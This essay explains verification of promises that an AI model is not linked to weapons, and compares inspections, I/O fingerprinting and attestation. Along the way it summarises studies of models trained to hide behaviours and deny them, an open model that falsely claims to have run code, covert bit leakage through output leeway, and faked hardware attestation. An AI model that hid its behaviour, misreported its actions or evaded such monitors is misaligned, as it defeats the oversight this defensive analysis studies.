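# Promises about one AI deployment and promises about the model itself: what each assures a rival

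## Models, deployments and what a promise about connections covers

Governments and companies that run powerful AI systems sometimes promise that a system is not connected to certain machinery, such as weapons, power grids or military networks. Such a promise can cover one running installation of an AI model, or the model itself wherever it runs. The two promises may differ by only a few words, but they give a rival very different amounts of assurance, because the owner can copy the model, alter it or use it to train another.

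In a hypothetical case, State A has an AI model, M, and uses it at a military site, S, to analyse early-warning data, the radar and satellite readings that would show missiles were on their way. State A tells its rival, State B, that M has no link to missile launch systems. State B would like to believe this, because it could keep its own forces at a lower state of alert if M had no such link. If M were linked to the launchers, a misread radar echo could lead to a launch before anyone had looked at it.

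Here, State A makes the promise and State B is its rival. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call them the Prover and the Verifier in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The worry extends well beyond missiles. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that preventing a war might require credible evidence that a country has not turned its civilian AI to military use.

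### Weights and the deployment around them

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Programmers don't choose the weights themselves but use a training algorithm, which feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes, to improve its performance. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what researchers know about general-purpose AI. Training produces a very large file of numbers that is very expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy.

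To get an answer from M, somebody has to load the weights file onto chips and run it, which engineers call inference. Developers also surround the weights with filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, tools such as a web browser, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore separates the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

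A deployment is one running installation of a model, with its hardware, software, users and connections. At site S, that might mean a rack of servers in a locked room, data feeds from the radars, a program that turns raw readings into something M can process, and screens for the duty officers. All of these are part of the deployment, while M itself is only the weights.

The same weights can run in many deployments at once, and what is true of one deployment may be false of another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two commercial deployments with identical weights. Fable is open to the general public and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users, and it also powers Claude Security, a product that scans software for vulnerabilities. Thorough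 testing of Fable could show that it blocks a certain request, but not what Mythos does with the same request. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What counts as a connection

Integration means connecting a model's output to tools, networks, weapons or decisions. It comes in degrees, and three are worth keeping apart.

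In the mildest case, the model advises a person. M shows an assessment on a screen, and an officer reads it and decides what to do. In the next, the model acts through software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such "agents" by giving a model tools and memory so it can pursue a goal with much less human help. At site S, M might change the alert level in a database or send a message to another command post. In the third, the model controls equipment. Its output moves a machine or, in this example, goes to a launch system as an order.

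The boundaries are not sharp. If an officer has two minutes to decide and has never overruled M, then M is an adviser in name only. A database entry is just software, but it becomes part of the launch system once a launch computer starts reading it every few seconds.

State A's promise of "no link to missile launch systems" plainly excludes a cable from the servers at S to the launchers. The two states could disagree about whether it excludes the shared database. It can hardly exclude the officer who reads M's warning and telephones the launch command, since an early-warning site exists to pass on warnings. The states would have to agree on how direct a link must be to break the promise. A "forbidden connection" is then any connection that their agreed wording excludes.

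### The two promises as logical claims

Write $F(d)$ for "deployment $d$ has a forbidden connection", and let $s$ be the deployment of M at site S. A deployment-level commitment is the claim

$$\neg F(s)$$

or in words, "this deployment of M has no forbidden connection".

Now write $R(d)$ for "deployment $d$ runs M or anything derived from M", where a derivative is a model that somebody made by changing M's weights. A model-level commitment is the claim

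$$\forall d\,\bigl(R(d) \rightarrow \neg F(d)\bigr)$$

or "no deployment of M, or of anything derived from M, has a forbidden connection".

The second claim implies the first, given that S runs M, but the first does not imply the second. The two claims also need different evidence. Facts about one place settle $\neg F(s)$, so an inspector can check it by tracing every line out of the server room, without knowing which model is on the servers. The general claim covers everything State A runs. If A operated M in two hundred places and $F$ were true of only one, the claim would still be false.

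Suppose State A declares fifty computing sites and lets State B inspect ten, picked at random by B. If the only forbidden connection is at one of the fifty, B has a one in five chance of visiting that site. If the connection is at an undeclared site, B has no chance of visiting it, even if B inspects all fifty declared sites.

Baker and colleagues adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, to divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A deployment-level promise needs only something like the first task, at a single location, while a model-level promise needs both. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat will go where detection is least likely, so a scheme's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at its weakest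 point. Good inspections at S therefore add little to B's confidence in the general claim if nobody is checking elsewhere.

The small scale of some deployments makes this harder. Baker and colleagues mostly consider activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and they concede that smaller deployments could go undetected within the margins of error of some of their methods. A copy of M that does one narrow job at one missile base might well be that small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitors must first know about every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and officials know especially little about systems that AI companies use only internally, and there is little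 reason to expect armed forces to be more open.

B could also start at the launch systems and trace their inputs backwards, because "nothing that runs M has a forbidden connection" is logically equivalent to "nothing with a forbidden connection runs M". This approach leads towards a third kind of promise, about the weapon rather than the model. But as long as the promise names M, B would have to recognise M, or a descendant of M, on finding it.

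### Why limit connections instead of checking aims

On the face of it, B fears something M might do. Nobody can yet reliably read a neural network's aims from its weights, so B cannot get proof that M would never start a war, though asking for it may seem more direct than arguing about cables.

There has been progress on very small networks. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights alone which games it had learned to play. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could have done the same, because the network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" and corresponded directly to squares on a grid. A large language model's internals have no such labels.

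For larger models, the best evidence comes from tests on models deliberately trained to hide a behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of fourteen hidden behaviours, including geopolitical loyalties, and to not admit the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the network's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, and made almost no difference on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations.

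These figures depend on the set-up. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, and a better one would probably find more. But allowing it ten guesses was generous, and the team planted the behaviours with fairly light training. A state that wanted to conceal something could put in much more effort. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining model behaviour, also notes that it is unclear how far results on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

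*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which retrains a small fraction of a model's adjustable numbers on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up faster than one that does not. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from their counterparts without them, but this method separated all five pairs. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Retraining 5% of its adjustable numbers produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that full retraining did, and at 0% for two behaviours used as a comparison.

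To apply this to M, though, State B would need A's permission to retrain M and a suspicion specific enough to write examples of. Kane and colleagues also say they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

All these techniques are better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) at Google DeepMind. He is hopeful about using it to demonstrate that a model has bad aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". State B wants a clean result to show that the model has no fault, but these techniques provide only weak evidence of that.

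Two leading teams have also moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six others. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached their answers.

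Even with better science, B would need some form of access to M's weights to examine them, and those weights may be among A's most valuable secrets. Harack sees promise in confidential computing, a family of chip features that lets one party run an agreed test on another's private data and see only the result. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand a determined great power. Even if the test worked perfectly and showed that M has no wish to harm anyone and obeys its operators, B would still have to worry about what the operators will tell M to do, because an obedient model connected to the launchers is a danger to B whenever A's leaders are.

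Connections are easier to check. A cable, a network port or a radio link is a physical thing at a known place, and an inspector can look for it without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about international agreements on AI partly because physical access to data centres can often substitute for the many technical tools that do not exist yet. Even a thorough search of one site can miss things, though, and someone can add a connection after the inspectors leave.

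B can check limits on connections, but it must repeat the check everywhere M might run, because an inspector's finding about wiring applies only to the site inspected. If B could read M's aims from the weights, that finding would hold for every exact copy of M, because the copies have identical weights.

### Ways round a promise about one site

State A can give a launch system the benefit of M's abilities without breaking its promise about site S. It can copy M's weights to a second site and connect the copy to the launchers. It can fine-tune M, which means training it further on new data, and connect the derivative. Or it can distill M, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of M (the teacher), and connect the student.

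A model-level promise in the form above covers the copy and the derivative. Because the student was not made by changing M's weights, the promise covers it only if the two states include students in the text.

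## What governments and companies have promised so far

State A's promise names a model, a place and a kind of machinery. Most real promises about military AI are vaguer, and none of the best-known ones is about the model itself. Some restrict a decision, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, while others restrict particular deployments. They also differ in whom they bind, who can check them and what they still allow.

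### Statements by the United States and China

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* This promise covers only the decision, so it permits many connections between M and nuclear systems. State A could connect M directly to the launch system and still keep the promise, as long as an officer had to approve every launch. In the notation used earlier, $F(s)$ could be true without the promise being broken. M could also do all the work that leads up to the decision, from reading the radars to recommending a response. A hurried officer's approval might then be a formality, and the statement doesn't define "human control" in a way that would settle whether such approval was enough.

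The statement binds the two governments politically but not legally, and it does not bind any other nuclear power. It also gives neither government a way to check on the other. Who decides on a launch depends on procedures inside a country's nuclear command, which a government is very unlikely to let a rival inspect. The statement still has some value, because a government that openly handed the decision to a machine would be seen to break its word, but it does not address State B's worry about what State A might do in secret.

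Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American readout (the government's own summary of the meeting) has almost the same wording on AI but uses "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's preferred term for the technology.

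None of this restricts a model, a deployment or a weapon. The Chinese readout included the line "AI must be kept under human control", but that is even less definite than the 2024 statement because it does not identify which decisions a human must make. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and so are not arms control. She suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps like those the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War to make accidental escalation less likely.

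By that standard, the incident channel could be useful. If M malfunctioned and gave a false warning of an attack, State A could tell State B why its forces had just gone on alert. But State A would choose what to report, and State B would learn nothing about M's connections when there was no incident.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports the interview. As Bessent describes it, the understanding is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

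It is hard to tell how much broader it is, because Bessent described it in several ways. He went on to rule out autonomy for "major military actions", and later in the interview said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. An AI system's choice of target for a single drone is a military decision, but perhaps not a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who forwards M's recommendation to the launch crew is involved in the launch, even if the officer could not have stopped it.

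A written text might resolve this, but neither government seems to have published one. The Reuters story quotes only Bessent's spoken remarks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The two leaders did not sound close to a binding agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

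If State A made State B a promise in this form, B would have trouble identifying a clear violation short of a major attack that no human had approved, and by then the promise would be of little use to B.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's contract with its own government is a different kind of promise, with far more technical detail. On 27 February 2026 the company agreed to provide its models on the classified networks of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its competitor Anthropic had refused to sign a similar deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned that decision in August.

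OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI relies partly on where its models run to enforce these limits. The agreement is "cloud-only", so the models stay in data centres and military users reach them over a network. OpenAI does not put them on "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone.

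OpenAI also runs the safety software around the models, including classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor large ones and can block some of their actions. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military users. OpenAI argues that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

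All of this is a deployment-level commitment, but a fairly strong one of its kind because the supplier keeps control of part of the deployment. OpenAI's software can examine every request that goes through it, while an inspector sees a site only on the day of a visit.

### Does an autonomous weapon need the model on board?

OpenAI's main argument about weapons is that a cloud deployment could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need to run the model on the device itself. OpenAI does not explain why, but the reasons are easy to infer. A drone that has to find and attack a moving target cannot wait several seconds for an answer from a distant data centre, and it has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. It therefore needs a model on board, which the contract does not provide.

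For small drones near the front line, this is a good argument. The Intercept cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones that already work this way, running machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

Keeping OpenAI's models off the device gives much weaker assurance for weapons that can be controlled from far away. Armed forces have flown armed drones over satellite links from other continents for more than twenty years. A model in a data centre could send the orders instead of a pilot, at least when the link is good and a few seconds' delay does not matter. A model could also choose the targets before take-off and leave the flying to simpler software on board. No human would then have chosen the targets, even though no OpenAI model was on the device.

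State A's launchers are an even clearer case because they sit at fixed sites with protected communication lines. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a model in a data centre has time to read the radar data and send an order. M could run entirely in the cloud and still have the connection to the launchers that State B fears. State B needs to know where M's output goes, but a cloud-only rule restricts only the location of the weights.

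That leaves the safety software and the staff to catch a forbidden connection. A classifier examines the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. A request to rank twelve radar tracks by threat may look the same whether the answer goes to an officer's screen or to a fire-control computer. OpenAI's engineers might notice the difference if they helped build the system, but only where they work. The cloud-only rule does not make an autonomous weapon impossible, but it keeps requests within reach of OpenAI's monitoring, which a copy of the model on a drone might escape.

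### The contract's wording

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ban does not apply where no such rule requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force". That principle is looser still, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that a machine chose.

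The Pentagon could change its own policy, but OpenAI says a later change would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for the requirement to test systems before use, but the sentence about human control has no date. OpenAI has not published the other parts of the contract, which might fix this.

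OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement within days, after complaints about surveillance. The language added on 2 March 2026 prohibits the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. The announcement contained no change to the terms on weapons.

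Contract documents became public in September after The Intercept sued for them. One version of the contract required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, took this to mean "little or no safeguards". OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract does not contain it.

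The Pentagon gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was the signed contract. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that it was, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final version. None of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI, but the Pentagon had still not released the correct version when the article came out in September.

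OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon eventually backed it, so the phrase may well have been only a proposal. But the agreement of 27 February kept the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", which suggests the two sides at least discussed altered versions of OpenAI's models for military work. The government blacked out the text under that heading. It also blacked out all of a section called "System Oversight", the part most likely to describe who checks what.

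Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast some doubt on the companies' supposed limits on military use. OpenAI's spokesman replied that its tools refuse uses that cross the red lines and that the signed agreement contains the same restrictions. Outsiders, including foreign governments, cannot settle the disagreement from the published text, and OpenAI's staff with security clearances could not realistically tell China what they have seen on a classified American network.

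### Other contracts and other suppliers

The cloud-only clause applies only to OpenAI's February agreement. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a separate $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, which was active when OpenAI announced the March amendment. The February agreement does not limit work under that contract, which may have limits of its own.

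It also does not limit anyone else's models. In a statement reposted on Campfyre, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Google's contract gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. If OpenAI refused to supply a model for some weapon, the Pentagon could ask another company.

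A supplier may not know how its customer is using a model. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite the Pentagon's ban on the company. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI claims closer oversight of its deployment and may have it, but State B would still be relying on the supplier's knowledge as well as its honesty.

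### One model under several sets of limits

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are a clear commercial example of one model with different limits for different users. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and called them "the same underlying model". Versions 5.1 and 5.2 follow the same pattern.

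The safeguards on Fable 5 are mostly separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. In the other sessions, Fable's performance was effectively the same as Mythos's.

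Fable and Mythos differ greatly in cybersecurity. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when its safeguards were set to block requests outright, although the tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic said that Mythos, with its cyber safeguards lifted, had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world at the time. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

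These limits are voluntary, and Anthropic is the main party able to check whether it keeps them. It stores 30 days of traffic from both products for that purpose. An external bug bounty on the public version ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board), but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. These results do not apply to Mythos.

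Anthropic ran its alignment assessment, a set of tests for behaviour such as deception, on Mythos and inferred that Fable would score similarly because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable because the tests measure tendencies that come largely from the weights. The same inference would fail for the filters, or for the setup around M at site S.

| Pledge | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Who can check it | What it leaves free |
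|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, politically | Each government, on its own forces only | AI in warning and advice, and any connection that leaves the decision to a human |
| Washington readouts, September 2026 | Nothing specific | Both governments, politically | Each side can see whether the other talks and reports incidents | Every model, deployment and connection |
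| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Military decisions, or perhaps only major actions, without a human | Both governments, by Bessent's account | Nobody, under any published procedure | Anything with a human "involved" |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Deployments under one contract | OpenAI and the Pentagon | OpenAI, through its software and cleared staff | Other lawful uses, other contracts and other companies' models |
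| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | What each deployment will help with | Anthropic, by its own policy | Anthropic, with some outside testing of Fable | The same model with fewer safeguards for approved users |

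## What an inspection of one deployment tells a rival

None of these pledges allows foreign inspections. Suppose State A goes further and invites State B to inspect site S, with any equipment the two can agree on. State B could hardly get better evidence for a promise about a single deployment, so this case suggests the most assurance that such a promise can give.

### Declaring the equipment and looking at it

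State A starts by declaring the servers and chips at S by serial number and mapping every cable that enters or leaves the server room, including what each one connects to. B has no reason to trust this document, since A wrote it, but it gives the inspectors something definite to check. If A declares twelve cables and the inspectors find a thirteenth, that is a violation, whatever A says the cable is for.

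Inspectors then visit S, count the chips and follow the cables. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections like these could begin immediately, with cameras to show that declared chips stay where they are. A careful visit shows that the declared equipment exists and that no cable the inspectors could find ran from S to a launcher that day. To rule out a connection, they would have to recognise every way of sending a signal. A radio transmitter can be small enough to hide inside a server, and ordinary power lines can carry data.

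It also assumes that A lets inspectors look everywhere, which is unlikely at an early-warning site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that would show A is keeping its word could also make A less safe. Inspectors who see which radars feed S, and how quickly, learn something about how to get a missile past them. The paper advises states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, but a site that reads military radar data cannot follow that advice. A would probably cover some screens and close some rooms, so B could not rule out a hidden cable in one of the closed rooms.

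### Monitoring what goes in and out

S has to send its warnings to somebody, so B cannot ask A to disconnect S entirely. B can ask for a record of everything that passes through the permitted connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would produce such a record without showing B any of A's data.

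The device relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash. The device sits on every line out of the data centre, calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to B, while A stores the traffic itself. Later, B picks some of the hashes and A has to enter the matching data into a secure computing facility. The facility checks that the data give the right hashes, then re-runs M on the recorded inputs to check whether M produces the recorded outputs, and B learns only whether the records pass.

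Neither state has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light in two, gives A a copy of everything the device sends to B, so A can check that it contains only hashes. The device also overwrites the parts of each message's address label where A could hide a signal. When this requires random numbers, both states contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.

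Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of its records. That suits a commercial data centre, where a violation worth committing takes a lot of computing. But a link to a launcher might only ever carry one message. If one record in a million were false, 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a false one. S is small enough that B could demand every record, but the facility would then have to repeat all of M's work.

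Hidden signals cause a similar problem. Because of tiny rounding differences, re-running a model does not always give exactly the same output, so the facility has to allow some leeway. A cheat can use that leeway to hide information in the model's choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

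On the same assumptions, a rack of 72 chips at S could leak about 14,400 bits a second. At that rate, copying out the one-terabyte model would take more than seventeen years, but sending an order to launch would take a fraction of a second. The device would therefore be much better at keeping M's weights inside S than stopping M from sending a short order. Engineers may be able to remove most of the leeway by making the computation exactly repeatable, but Cankaya and colleagues accept that trying to block every bit is probably futile.

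The device is still a design, and its makers say it needs testing. It also works only if messages can't leave except through the lines it monitors, so guards and inspectors have to rule out radio and other side routes. The record shows only a message's first destination. If S sends an alert to a command post and a computer there passes it on to the launchers, the traffic at S looks innocent.

### Attestation

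B may also want to know which model is on the servers. Attestation lets someone check remotely what software a machine is running before trusting it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart suggest including a hash of the weights and code in the attestation. B could compare the hash from S with the hash from an earlier test to confirm that S is running the same M that B's experts examined.

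The code matters as much as the weights, because a few lines of software between M and the network could forward every high-threat assessment to a second address. If A shows B the code, attestation gives B evidence that S started up with that version. If B has not read the code, a hash of it shows only that nobody has changed it. Attestation also does not show where the cables lead, and a copy of M wired to a launcher would give the same hash of the weights.

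The signature also has to be genuine, and A, which holds the machines, may be able to fake it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with physical access can make current hardware pass attestation falsely, and notes that chip makers treat such attacks as out of scope. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that the technology is supposed to stop exactly this kind of attack. The chip makers' position may be reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but it does not help B at S, where A is both the party being checked and the one with physical access.

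Researchers often make the same exclusion. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, leaves out sophisticated physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of large models, leaves out attackers who swap one chip for another. B could post guards or install cameras to prevent tampering, but attestation would then depend on the physical security it might have replaced. If A's own industry made the chips, B would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not helped A.

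When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, NVIDIA's version of the technology worked on only one H100 chip at a time, which is too few for a large model. The *Benchmarking* paper describes newer systems that protect several linked chips at once, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that attestation on AI chips needs more research and development before governments could rely on it. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could get around both the chips' own security features and separate monitoring devices.

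Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. Site S resembles both cases, because it is a fixed computer room and also part of a military system that its owner wants to keep secret.

### Coming back without warning

A single visit shows the state of the deployment on one day. If A had a forbidden cable in place a tenth of the time, one visit at a random moment would have a 10% chance of finding it, and twelve such visits would have a 72% chance ($1 - 0.9^{12}$). These figures hold only if A has no warning of the visits.

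In the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were looking for equipment from Iraq's secret uranium programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reports that Iraq turned them away from a military camp that held the equipment. When Iraq let them in three days later, the equipment was gone. The inspectors then went to another camp without notice. While guards argued with them at the gate, two of the team climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the missing equipment.

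Iraq needed all those vehicles because it was moving huge magnets, but A could unplug a network cable in seconds, so even an argument with inspectors at the gate would give it enough time. Equipment that monitors S continuously is therefore more useful to B than frequent visits, because A would have to interrupt or fool it, and B would notice an interruption.

Inspectors cannot find a cable that A has not yet laid, however often they visit. A could keep its promise for years and then connect M to the launchers in a crisis, when B would most need the promise to hold. Continuous monitoring might warn B of this, if A left it running.

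### From site S to the model

Suppose everything at S works and the inspectors find nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for verifying how a model is used: all running copies are known, and each has the intended oversight. The inspection shows that one copy of M has the intended oversight, but not how many other copies are running. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to find out is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centres, which requires far more than access to S.

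Nuclear inspections once had the same gap. Before the Gulf War, the IAEA visited Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but according to Thorne, these took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the war, Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Iraq had done much of the work elsewhere, including at Tarmiya, which it had described as a transformer factory. The Congressional Research Service (2017) says the regular inspections had left the programme "virtually undetected".

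The inspectors may have done a good job at the places they visited. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains, the IAEA could check that a country's declaration was correct but not that it was complete. The agency later gained wider powers through the Additional Protocol, but not every country has accepted it. In its safeguards statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for 78 countries without the protocol in force. If B's inspectors were equally careful, they would report that the declared deployment at S had no forbidden connection, and say nothing about M in general.

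The engineers who maintain M at S are a partial exception, because they may know whether copies exist elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart recommend interviewing people in neutral places, with guarantees of safety for those who talk. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among the few methods that need no new technology. They add that the methods' effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. B might still learn more about the rest of A's programme from an interview with an engineer from S than from any amount of equipment in the server room.

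### How far a clean inspection should change B's mind

A calculation with invented numbers, which come from no study, shows how large the gap can be. Let "cheating" mean that A has connected M, or something derived from it, to the launchers anywhere, whether or not this breaks the wording of the promise about S. Three probabilities matter. (The letters $s$ and $d$ stood for deployments in the earlier notation; here they are probabilities.)

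- $p$ is B's belief, before the inspection, that A is cheating somewhere.
- $s$ is the chance that the cheating, if there is any, runs through an inspected site.
- $d$ is the chance that the inspectors catch cheating that does run through an inspected site.

If A is cheating, the inspectors catch it with probability $sd$, so the result is clean with probability $1 - sd$. If A is honest, assume that the result is always clean. The overall chance of a clean result is then $p(1 - sd) + (1 - p)$, which simplifies to $1 - psd$. By Bayes' rule, B's belief that A is cheating after a clean inspection should be

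$$\frac{p(1 - sd)}{1 - psd}$$

Say B starts with a 30% suspicion and the inspectors are very good, so that $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.95$. If any cheating must run through S ($s = 1$), a clean result cuts the suspicion to about 2%. If there is an even chance that it runs through S, the suspicion falls only to 18%. If the chance is one in twenty, it falls to 29%, and B has learned almost nothing. The pattern is similar for a more trusting or a more suspicious rival:

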